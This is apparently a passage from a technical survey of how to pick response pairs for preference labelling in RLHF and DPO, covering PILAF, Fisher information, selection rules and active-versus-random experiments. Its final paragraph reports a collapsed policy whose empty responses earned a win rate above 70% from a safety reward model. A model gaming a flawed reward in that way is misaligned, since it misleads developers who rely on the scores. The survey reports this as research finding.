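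Chen and colleagues prove that over many rounds this process can collapse the policy onto a few responses. If raters' preferences are cyclic (A over B, B over C and C over A), the policy can oscillate instead. These failures occur when updates are aggressive and most samples are on-policy. Chen and colleagues also identify milder settings that guarantee convergence.

Coverage can also fall while the policy appears to improve. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the starting policy gives the optimal response at least one time in six. Under REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, this response becomes exponentially rare even though the average reward keeps rising, and the usual penalty doesn't prevent this. A developer who sampled only from the current policy at that stage would almost never show raters the best response, which is a good reason to include some responses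 from older policies.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose resetting the reference policy to the latest policy after each stage of training. Kim and colleagues warn that these resets multiply the effect of the reward, because each round applies it again on top of the last. After five rounds, a reward gap that should make one response $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as another makes it $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely. The two groups disagree because Huang and colleagues want the highest reward, for which concentrating on the best response is fine, while Kim and colleagues want the policy to keep the spread that the original penalty implies.

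### PILAF

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derive a way of drawing pairs from the goal of policy training, which is to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r^*$ is the raters' true reward and KL, which sets the size of the usual penalty, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. Labels train the model to predict raters' choices, which is a slightly different goal.

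The Bradley-Terry loss corrects the model in proportion to $\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the model's current score gap for a pair and $\Delta^*$ is the true gap. The gradient of $J$ depends instead on $\Delta^* - \Delta$. If the current gap is 0 and should be 1, the correction from the loss is 0.231. If the gap is 3 and should be 4, the correction is only 0.029, about eight times smaller for the same error in reward.

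PILAF compensates by drawing more pairs with large gaps. It uses two variants of the current policy, built from DPO's implied reward $r$:

$$\pi^+ \propto \pi\, e^{\,r}, \qquad \pi^- \propto \pi\, e^{-r}, \qquad r = \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

The optimistic variant $\pi^+$ favours responses that training has made more likely, and the pessimistic variant $\pi^-$ moves back towards the reference policy. For each prompt, the developer flips a coin. On heads, one response comes from each variant, and on tails both come from the current policy. In the exact version, the coin is biased and each prompt has a weight in the loss. A pair's total influence is then proportional to

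$$\pi(a)\,\pi(b)\,\big(2 + e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta}\big) = \frac{\pi(a)\,\pi(b)}{\sigma'(\Delta)}.$$

For small errors, $\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\Delta)$ is approximately $\sigma'(\Delta)(\Delta^* - \Delta)$. The slope $\sigma'(\Delta)$ cancels and leaves $\Delta^* - \Delta$, as in the gradient of $J$. Feng and colleagues prove that the gradient of the loss equals a negative constant times the gradient of $J$, plus a second-order error. So, to first order, a step that lowers the loss also raises the true objective. In the numerical example, the pair with a gap of 3 gets 5.5 times the influence of the pair with a gap of 0, relative to plain sampling. This reduces the eightfold difference between the corrections to a factor of 1.4, and the remaining difference is the second-order error.

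The practical version uses a fair coin and drops the weights. This is accurate if $r$ varies little between responses to the same prompt. If $r$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the exact probability of heads is 73%. The practical version also applies the variants one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If $h$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the logits of the current and reference policies, the scores that a softmax converts into token probabilities, the variants use

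$$\pi^+:\ (1+\beta)\,h - \beta\,h_{\text{ref}}, \qquad \pi^-:\ (1-\beta)\,h + \beta\,h_{\text{ref}}.$$

Suppose the odds of one token over another are 4 to 1 under the current policy and 2 to 1 under the reference policy, and $\beta = 0.1$. The optimistic odds are then 4.29 to 1 and the pessimistic odds 3.73 to 1. Such small differences add up over a long response. In the first round, the current and reference policies are the same, so PILAF reduces to plain sampling.

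The derivation assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that the current gaps are already close to the true ones. The token rule also assumes that the formula for $r$ holds for unfinished responses. A separate large-sample result, derived from a general formula for the information in a comparison, shows that PILAF's estimates are most precise for the quantities that $J$ is most sensitive to. This result assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true reward exactly.

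Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. They used a Skywork reward model as the simulated rater. In iterative DPO, they started from a policy trained with one round of plain sampling, labelled a large batch of pairs, and then trained on the batch. In online DPO, they generated and labelled new pairs at every training step. The best-of-8 method used the policy's implied reward to pick the pair, and the hybrid method drew one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.

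| Setting | Method | Reward | KL | Objective $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Plain | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
| Iterative | Best-of-8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
| Iterative | Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 |
| Iterative | PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |
| Online | Plain | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Online | Best-of-8 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Online | Hybrid | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
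| Online | PILAF | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

PILAF had the highest reward and objective in both settings. The online hybrid's reward and KL imply an objective of −8.07, not the reported −8.96, but the hybrid ranks last with either value. In the iterative setting, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. Online, its reward was close to that of plain sampling, and its advantage came mostly from a lower KL. Another online test started from a policy that had overfitted to old data, and PILAF again ended with a higher reward and a much lower KL than plain sampling.

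This method needs no extra labels, but generation takes 1.5 times as much compute. Each response from either variant requires running both the current and the reference policy, so half the pairs need four model runs instead of two. The extra compute is usually worthwhile when people provide the labels.

These results are promising, but the simulated rater's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model by construction, so the experiments did not test the method's central assumption. The same reward model also judged the final policies. The hybrid method used a modified loss as well, so its results don't isolate the effect of sampling. Feng and colleagues call for tests with larger models and human raters.

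### Temperature and nucleus sampling

The settings used to generate text can also remove responses from the pool before anyone chooses a pair. Temperature is a constant that divides the logits, so values below 1 make likely tokens more likely and rare ones rarer. Nucleus sampling, or top-$p$, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

Suppose a policy gives four possible opening words probabilities of 60%, 30%, 7% and 3%, and the last one begins a refusal. The table shows how often the refusal appears.

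| Setting | Probability of the refusal | Average draws to see one |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 | 3% | 33 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 1% | 103 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 0.004% | about 24,000 |
| Temperature 0.8, top-$p$ 0.95 | 0 | never |

The settings in the last row are ordinary. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), for example, uses them to generate candidate responses for testing reward models. If policy training then samples at a temperature of 1 without top-$p$, the reward model will have to score some of the policy's refusals that no rater could have seen.

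*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends generating four to eight responses per prompt at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, from several models. Sampling at 1.0 keeps rare responses in the pool unless top-$p$ removes them. Developers should record these settings with each response, because importance weights can correct for a known temperature, although they can't restore responses that had no chance of being drawn.

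## What makes a comparison informative

After generating a pool of responses, the developer has to decide which pairs raters should compare. A pair adds little information if nearly every rater would choose the same response, because one more vote for it would barely change the fitted scores. Statisticians measure what a label adds by its Fisher information, which determines how precisely a large sample of labels can estimate the preference model's parameters.

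### The information in one label

Suppose again that a response's score is a weighted sum of known features, with weights $\theta$. Let $z$ be the difference between the two responses' features and $p = \sigma(z^\top\theta)$ the probability that a rater chooses the first response. If $y$ is 1 when the rater chooses it and 0 otherwise, the log-likelihood of the label is $y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$. Its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $(y-p)\,z$. This averages to zero at the true weights, and its covariance is the Fisher information:

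$$I = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2\big]\, z z^\top = p(1-p)\, z z^\top.$$

The first factor is the variance of the rater's choice. The second is the outer product of $z$ with itself, a matrix that records which combinations of features the comparison tests.

Feng and colleagues prove a more general version in their analysis of PILAF. For a neural reward model, $z$ becomes the difference between the gradients of the two scores. For any sampling distribution, if $\Sigma$ is the average information per comparison, the covariance of the parameter errors after $n$ labels is at most a constant times $\Sigma^{-1}/n$. As before, this holds for large samples and assumes a correct Bradley-Terry model.

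The table shows how the first factor shrinks as the gap between the scores grows. The last column gives the standard error of the estimated gap after 100 labels on that pair alone.

| True gap | Chance the first response wins | $p(1-p)$ | Relative to a tie | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 79% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 42% | 0.31 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 7% | 0.75 |

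One label on a pair with no gap gives as much information as 14 labels on a pair with a gap of 4. At a gap of 4, only about two raters in 100 choose the worse response, and the estimated gap depends heavily on the exact number. The estimate is 4.6 if one rater does so and 3.5 if three do. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares labelling such a pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

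### Why the responses must also differ

A tie provides little information if the two responses are nearly the same. Suppose the only features are accuracy and warmth, with weights of 2 and 1. If one response is 1 unit more accurate and 2 units colder than the other, the feature difference is $z = (1, -2)$ and the gap in score is zero. Two near-copies with $z = (0.1, -0.2)$ are also tied, but their label has only a hundredth of the information, because the outer product of $z$ with itself grows with the square of the difference. A label on the first pair is therefore much more useful for estimating how raters trade accuracy against warmth.

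Ties between very different responses can show that accuracy counts twice as much as warmth, but they can't determine the overall scale of the scores. If both weights doubled to 4 and 2, every tied pair would still be tied. The scale matters because policy training balances the score against the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

The information a comparison gives about the scale is the squared gap times $p(1-p)$. This is zero for a tie and highest at a gap of about 2.4, where 92% of raters choose the better response. Even a gap of 4 gives more information about the scale than a gap of 1. A good dataset therefore needs some pairs with clear winners. Shen and colleagues likewise recommend moderate differences in reward.

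### What the selection rules minimise

Let $M$ be the sum of the information matrices of the chosen comparisons. Its inverse approximates the covariance of the errors in the estimate of $\theta$. The size of a matrix can be measured in many ways, so a developer needs a criterion for comparing the $M$ of different sets of labels.

D-optimal design maximises the determinant of $M$. This minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid, the region of weights that are plausible given the labels. G-optimal design instead minimises the variance $z^\top M^{-1} z$ of the least certain predicted gap among the candidate pairs.

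Ensemble disagreement replaces the formula with several reward models trained on the same labels. The developer picks the pairs whose predicted gaps vary most across the models, to reduce that variation. This can select pairs whose outcome is already nearly certain. If one model predicts a gap of 6 and another a gap of 10, both predictions still imply at least a 99.7% chance that the better response wins.

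Expected information gain measures disagreement about the rater's choice instead. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, define it as the expected fall in the entropy of the parameters, and show that it equals

$$H[y] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H[y \mid \theta].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the uncertainty of the average prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual models. If half the plausible models give a response a 90% chance of winning and half give it 10%, the average prediction is 50% and the expected gain is $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. If all the models predict 50%, the expected gain is zero.

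Shen and colleagues note that when the uncertainty about the weights is roughly Gaussian, minimising its entropy amounts to D-optimal design. Both criteria favour labels that reduce uncertainty about the parameters as a whole, regardless of which prompts the model will be used on. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) warns that reducing uncertainty about parameters may not reduce uncertainty about predictions. For example, a label might improve the estimate of a weight that matters only for prompts nobody sends.

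Shen and colleagues illustrate the differences between selection methods with a simulated reward defined on a plane. D-optimal selection chose varied points and used many of them as anchors, often comparing several others with the same one. Choosing pairs with predictions near 50% mostly matched points with similar rewards. Choosing pairs with the widest predicted gaps repeatedly compared extreme points with many others.

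### When only the order matters

Zhao and Jun, in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D-optimal and G-optimal design depend only on the width of a confidence interval, not on where it lies. Suppose the interval for one gap runs from 1 to 7 and the interval for another runs from −0.2 to 0.3. The first is 12 times as wide, but it lies entirely above zero, so we already know which response is better. If only the order matters, the next label should go to the second pair.

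They therefore divide the uncertainty of each pair by the size of its gap. If $\lambda_z$ is the share of labels that goes to pair $z$, their design is

$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_{\lambda}\, \max_{z}\, \frac{\sqrt{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} z}}{|z^\top\theta^*|}, \qquad H(\lambda) = \sum_{z} \lambda_z\, p_z(1-p_z)\, z z^\top.$$

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels to divide between two pairs that test unrelated features and have true gaps of 0.5 and 4. The table shows how each criterion would divide the labels if the true gaps were known.

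| Criterion | Labels on close pair | Labels on wide pair | Standard error, close | Standard error, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 500 | 500 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| G-optimal | 70 | 930 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Zhao and Jun | 828 | 172 | 0.07 | 0.57 |

G-optimal design spends 93% of the budget on the pair whose order is obvious, because each of its labels has so little information. The close pair's gap is then only two standard errors from zero, and its order will come out wrong about 2% of the time. Under Zhao and Jun's design, both gaps are about seven standard errors from zero. (Many papers leave $p(1-p)$ out of the G-optimal formula, in which case it would also split the labels equally here.)

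The true gaps are unknown in practice, so Zhao and Jun also propose a greedy rule. At each step it picks the pair whose interval must shrink the most to exclude zero, measured as the interval's half-width minus the absolute estimated gap. For $d$ unrelated pairs, all with a gap of 1 except for one with a small gap $\varepsilon$, their guarantee is $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels for picking the widest interval and $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$ for the greedy rule, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these come to 10,000 and 200. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) likewise finds that, in ordinary classification, active learning works best when it targets disagreement about which label is most likely.

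A developer who wants to rank responses or pick the best of several needs only the order of their rewards. Policy training also uses the size of the gap between rewards. With a penalty strength of 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the better response's probability relative to the other's by 2.7, while a gap of 7 multiplies it by about 1,100. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the policy trained on it.

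The size of the gap between two options also matters when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a choice between a safe, mediocre action and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. If the risky action is 1 point better 90% of the time, it is worth taking only if it is less than 9 points worse the rest of the time. The method gets some information about the size of the gap from how quickly a rater chooses, since faster choices often mean stronger preferences. It compares speeds only within groups, such as one rater's own comparisons, because some people are always faster than others. In simulations, it matched the accuracy of a standard Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data.

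### Disagreement that labels do not remove

Zhao and Jun's theory assumes that no pair is exactly tied. A tied pair's interval will usually include zero however many labels the pair gets, so their greedy rule can keep selecting it. Near-ties are almost as bad, since a true gap of 0.01 takes about 160,000 labels to reach two standard errors, and the answer would hardly matter. A developer could avoid this by setting a tolerance, for example by no longer labelling a pair once its gap is known to within 0.2, which takes about 400 labels for a tie.

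A reward model's prediction of 50% can mean two things. The model may have too few labels to predict which response raters prefer, or it may have enough to estimate quite precisely that they are evenly split. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. More labels reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

One possible rule always picks the pair whose predicted outcome has the highest entropy. For example, raters might split evenly between a rhyming poem and an equally good poem in free verse, while 90% of them choose a correct answer over a subtly wrong one. Each pair has 10 labels, divided 5 to 5 for the poems and 9 to 1 for the answers. If every probability was equally plausible at the start, the predicted chance that the next rater prefers the rhyming poem is 50%, and the chance that they prefer the correct answer is 83%. The entropies are 1 bit and 0.65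 bits, so the rule picks the poems.

The rule therefore picks the poems. The new label leaves the prediction close to 50%, so the rule picks the poems again, and the next 980 labels all go to them. By then, another label on the poems has an expected information gain of 0.0007 bits, while a label on the answers would have a gain of 0.055 bits, about 75 times as much. A rule based on expected information gain would have scored the two pairs almost equally at the start (0.058 and 0.055 bits) and moved between them as labels came in.

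This is consistent with the formula, in which a single label is most informative on a tie. D-optimal design scores a new label by how much information it adds to earlier labels, so repeated labels on the same pair are worth less and less. Houlsby and colleagues explain that pure entropy selection fails because it doesn't distinguish the model's uncertainty from noise in the observations.

*JUCAL* (2026) recommends collecting more labels when epistemic uncertainty dominates and measuring more variables for each example when aleatoric uncertainty does. In preference labelling, one such variable is the rater's identity. An even split might mean that every rater is indifferent, or that half of them always want rhyme and half never do, and a reward model with a single score for everyone can't distinguish these cases.

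Raters also differ in how consistently they choose. Liu and colleagues describe models in which the probability is $\sigma(\beta_j \times \text{gap})$, where a higher $\beta_j$ means that rater $j$ follows the underlying reward more closely. The information in a label is then $\beta_j^2\, p(1-p)\, z z^\top$. On a tie, a rater with $\beta_j = 2$ provides four times as much information as one with $\beta_j = 1$, but on a pair with a gap of 2 the more consistent rater provides only two thirds as much, because that rater's choice is nearly certain. It is therefore best to give close pairs to the most consistent raters. The survey also covers methods that choose the comparison and the rater together.

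To measure disagreement directly, a developer needs several labels per comparison. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) finds usable sets of repeated labels in MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. Without repeated labels, the developer has to rely on a model to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, which can go wrong. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) reports that, for emotion labels, selection by expected information gain collapsed while entropy and random selection remained stable. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that, with labels from several people on simulated control tasks, no active method outperformed its random version.

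### The case for wide gaps

The argument so far favours fairly close pairs. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue almost the opposite for training a policy. They hypothesise that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if neither is better than what it already writes.

In a simple test, researchers used DPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to prefer responses with three bold sections over responses with two. Before training, the model wrote 5.9 sections on average, so both kinds of response had fewer than usual. After training, it wrote 81.1. Training on the reversed pairs instead reduced the average to 1.1, and pairing three-section responses with each other left it almost unchanged at 6.1. When the researchers trained the model to imitate the three-section responses, the average fell to 4.4.

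They then applied the idea to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. For each prompt they paired a response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 1.5-billion-parameter version, and always treated the larger model's response as the better one. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which used much stronger models and GPT-4o's judgements, gave 63.0.

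Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from all pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark results improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two datasets made the policy worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. DPO training on these pairs made both responses less likely, which may be harmful when both are much better than the policy's own.

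They also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, in which a student learns to prefer one teacher's labels over a weaker teacher's. If $\alpha$ measures how closely a model's weights align with the true ones, the useful signal is

$$(\alpha_{\text{chosen}} - \alpha_{\text{rejected}})\,(1 - \alpha_{\text{student}}^2).$$

For teachers at 0.3 and 0.1 and a student at 0.6, this is $0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.128$. Imitating either teacher could make the student worse, but the difference between them still points in the right direction. Training helps if this signal outweighs the part of the teachers' errors that reinforces the student's errors. This part is usually small in high dimensions, because unrelated errors rarely align.

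Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested the hypothesis on reasoning tasks. They used mathematics problems as prompts, kept the model that wrote the rejected responses fixed, and used increasingly strong models to write the chosen ones. Results in science and coding improved steadily, but mathematics improved little. When they used a simulated rater to estimate the quality gap in each pair, training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps matched or beat training on all 16,500. A gap between models does not always help, however. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), training on pairs from a 7-billion- and a 3-billion-parameter search model lowered a stronger model's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

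### Estimating a reward or training a policy

The arguments for near-ties and for wide gaps have different premises, which the table sets side by side.

| | Near-ties | Wide gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Estimate the raters' reward | Improve a policy |
| Known beforehand | The candidate responses | The responses and, usually, which is better |
| Purpose of the pair | To find out what raters prefer | To show the policy a direction of improvement |
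| Why the gap matters | An unpredictable choice has more information | The assumed order is more often right and the contrast is clearer |
| Main risk | Near-copies, coin flips and an unknown scale | A difference that is irrelevant, or two responses that are both better than the policy's |

Geng and colleagues inferred the order of each pair from the size of the models, so they did not need raters. A human label on such a pair would mostly have confirmed what they had assumed. Their results are therefore little help in deciding which pairs are worth paying raters to compare. The information formula is also of little use for predicting which pairs will improve a policy.

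If a model starts with no preference between the responses, the average DPO or reward-model update from one human label is proportional to $p - 0.5$, which is 0.12 for the pair with a gap of 0.5 and 0.48 for the pair with a gap of 4. The wide pair therefore moves the model about four times as far in the right direction on average. But a label on the close pair gives 13 times as much information about the size of its gap, though it favours the worse response 38% of the time. A reward model can average out such errors over many labels, while a short DPO run on one label per pair has less chance to.

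This suggests training the policy directly on wide-gap pairs whose order is known, and collecting most human labels on close pairs that differ in their features, with some moderate-gap pairs to set the scale. No experiment described here tests this full combination.

One result suggests that small gaps are better for training policies too. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, ranked labelled pairs by how much higher an already trained DPO model scored the chosen response than the rejected one. Training on the 10% with the smallest gaps produced better reward models and policies than other selection methods did, and beat training on the full dataset in more than two thirds of cases. They argue that DPO's gradient shrinks as the model's gap in favour of the chosen response grows, so a model can learn more from pairs with small gaps.

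However, this gap is a model's estimate, and the raters' true gap may be much wider. Qi and colleagues also rank by the signed gap, so their selection starts with pairs on which the model disagrees with the label. Some of these labels correct a real error in the model, and others are mistakes of the kind that *RLTHF* tries to reverse. The most useful pairs for training a policy may be those that raters find easy and the model gets wrong, but a developer can't identify them from the model's gap alone.

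## Does active selection beat random sampling?

A random sample is free to draw and doesn't depend on a model's predictions of which labels will be useful. Active selection adds cost and complexity, so it is worth using only if it improves on random sampling enough to justify them. Experiments comparing the two have produced conflicting results, partly because their designs differ.

### Early results with small models

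Active selection had an early success in mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model to judge each step of a solution. For labelling, they favoured solutions that the reward model scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because these expose the model's mistakes. They estimated that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as under uniform sampling. Human raters labelled solutions chosen this way, but the estimate came from a smaller experiment in which a large reward model acted as the rater. The method also requires known answers, which most prompts don't have.

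*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) introduces a two-step selector for DPO. The selector first estimates the entropy of the policy's responses to each prompt in a large random batch, by generating eight responses per prompt and averaging their negative log-probabilities. It keeps the prompts with the highest entropy and generates two responses to each. It then sends the rater the pairs with the largest absolute gap in DPO's implicit reward, $|r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)|$. On Reddit posts, the selector reduced 8,192 prompts to 2,048 and then to 128 pairs.

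Selecting pairs with a wide implicit gap is meant to find those on which the policy is confidently wrong. At a gap of 3, a label that contradicts the policy has a weight of 0.95 in the DPO update, and a label that agrees with it has a weight of 0.05. A pair with no gap has a weight of 0.5 whichever way it is labelled, so a wide-gap pair has a larger average weight only if the policy is wrong about it more than half the time. This selection method therefore helps less when the policy already predicts preferences well.

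The experiments used two models with about 800 million parameters, with GPT-4 as both rater and judge. The table gives win rates, averaged over nine runs, against the starting model for film reviews and against a human-written summary for Reddit posts.

| Task | Labels | Random | Gap only | Entropy, then gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
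| Reddit summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

On film reviews, the two-step selector reached 89% with 512 labels, slightly above the 88% that random sampling reached with 768, so it needed about a third fewer labels. Selecting by entropy alone gave no consistent improvement, and Muldrew and colleagues recommend the simpler gap rule. No rule helped in the first batch of 128, because the policy and its reference are still identical then, so every implicit gap is zero.

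### Choosing among 30 models' responses

*ActiveUltraFeedback* supports active selection with a much larger experiment. Thirty open models from 12 families, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each respond to about 60,000 prompts. The method picks one pair of responses per prompt for a simulated rater. The researchers train 20 small networks to predict rewards from an existing reward model's features, and update them after every 64 prompts. The average of their predictions is the predicted reward, and the spread sets the width of an interval around it.

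Two proposed selection rules look for pairs that could have a wide gap in quality, an approach based on the delta learning hypothesis. Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a random value from each response's interval and picks the response with the highest value. It then draws again and picks the response with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest difference between the top of one response's interval and the bottom of the other's.

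The researchers compare these with three rules for dueling bandits, the problem of learning about a set of options by repeatedly comparing two of them. InfoMax picks the pair whose preference probability has the widest interval. Double Thompson Sampling (DTS) also draws random values, but both times it picks a response with the highest value. MaxMinLCB picks the response with the highest worst-case chance of beating any other, and pairs it with the response it is least certain to beat.

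Suppose the reward intervals are 1.5 to 2.5 for response A, −1 to 3 for B, and −1.5 to −0.5 for C. A is reliably good, B is uncertain, and C is reliably poor.

| Rule | Pair chosen |
|---|---|
| DRTS | A and C (73%), B and C (25%), A and B (2%) |
| DeltaUCB | B and C |
| InfoMax | A and B |
| DTS | A and B |
| MaxMinLCB | A and B |

The older rules never show the rater the poor response, but the new ones almost always do. The next table shows the effect on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The benchmark column gives the average gain on four tests after DPO, from a base of 0.506. The reward-model column gives the gain on RewardBench 2, from a base of 0.290. The last two columns give the simulated rater's average scores, out of 5, for the chosen and rejected responses.

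| Method | Benchmarks | Reward model | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| DTS | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.230 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Fixed pair of Qwen models | +0.137 | +0.100 | 4.5 | 2.9 |

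DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses but paired them with others that were nearly as good, and did worse than random sampling on both measures. InfoMax mostly chose small, older models, because their quality is hard to predict. It trained a reasonable reward model but a poor policy.

DPO trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat DPO trained on 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the paper's figure of one-sixth of the labels. Active selection saved far fewer labels for reward models, which needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match training on the full dataset.

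The policy result is fairly robust. Over five repeated runs, DRTS averaged +0.114 and DeltaUCB +0.101, still more than twice the gain from random pairs. Much of the average comes from AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses, but without it DRTS still gains 0.083 and random sampling 0.036. The reward-model result is less robust. DRTS and DeltaUCB averaged +0.277 and +0.282 over the repeated runs, about the same as the +0.278 from a single run of random sampling, although the settings may have differed.

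The advantage also depends on the training algorithm. With IPO, DRTS gained 0.158 and random sampling 0.123. With SimPO, another relative of DPO, the gains were 0.181 and 0.166, a difference about as large as the standard deviation between runs. Random pairs with SimPO beat DRTS pairs with DPO, so changing the algorithm helped more than changing the pairs. But active selection reached its best results with fewer labels.

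The fixed pair of Qwen models, which follows Geng and colleagues' method and needs no labels, gave the best DPO result. But the same data produced by far the worst reward model and did worse than random pairs when used for IPO and SimPO.

Counting only the new labels also leaves out the earlier preference data and the computing time that active selection relied on. The features come from a Skywork reward model, which had already been trained on a large preference dataset. A developer in a specialised field might not have such a model. Generating all 30 responses to every prompt took about 600 GPU hours, and the selection itself took only 32. Random sampling needs only two responses per prompt, which would take about 40 GPU hours to generate.

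### Tests of reward-model accuracy

Shen and colleagues studied reward models rather than policies. They compared eight methods on responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round, a method chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs from a pool of 22,500, and an existing reward model labelled them. They then tested how well the trained models ranked 500 responses to each of 2,000 new prompts, and how good the models' top choices were.

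D-optimal design did best and varied least between runs, whether or not it took earlier labels into account. It improved with smaller batches. Choosing the widest predicted gaps, choosing predictions near 50%, and using a Bayesian method based on expected information gain were all less accurate and less stable. Every method did better when raters could compare responses to different prompts, and selection by entropy improved most. The paper presents these results as curves and doesn't estimate how many labels D-optimal design saves.

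*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* uses human labels from the same Anthropic data. Zhao and Jun trained a linear reward model on fixed features from Gemma 2 2B, in batches of 50 comparisons, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The model consistently predicted held-out choices better when their greedy rule selected the pairs than when random sampling or any of four other active methods did. The greedy rule combines elements of D-optimal design, which was strong at first but then improved slowly, and of choosing pairs with a predicted preference near 50%, which started slowly and caught up later.

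Each reward model also chose the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the choices. The greedy rule's improvement over a baseline is expressed as a percentage of the baseline's own gain over a random choice. For example, if a random response scores 0, the baseline's choice 10 and the greedy rule's choice 10.5, the improvement is 5%. The greedy rule beat every baseline at all three labelling budgets, but some confidence intervals included zero. Its lead over D-optimal design was relatively small.

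### When random sampling wins

The main evidence against active selection comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which compares a version of Muldrew and colleagues' two-step selector with random sampling in online DPO, using the same labelling budget for both. The policies were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The simulated raters ranged from a weak DeBERTa reward model to GPT-5 and included Beaver-7B, a reward model specialised in safety. Each result averages three runs.

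Active selection did not consistently beat random sampling on win rate against the starting model. Random sampling had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, policy and judge, including all six that used GPT-5 models. On general instructions with GPT-5 as the judge, for example, Qwen2.5-7B won 54.7% of the time after random sampling and 49.0% after active selection, so the active version was no better than the starting model.

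The study also measured each policy's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, to check whether training had damaged its general abilities. Gemma-2B was an exception, because active selection did better than random sampling. On the harmlessness task, random sampling reduced Gemma-2B's accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with Beaver-7B as the judge and 12.4 points with DeBERTa. With active selection, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points. The random runs had standard deviations of 14 to 16 points, which suggests that some collapsed while others were fine.

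In one Gemma-2B run that collapsed, the average response length fell from 206 characters to zero. Its win rate according to Beaver-7B still rose above 70%, because Beaver-7B scored empty responses above the starting model's answers.

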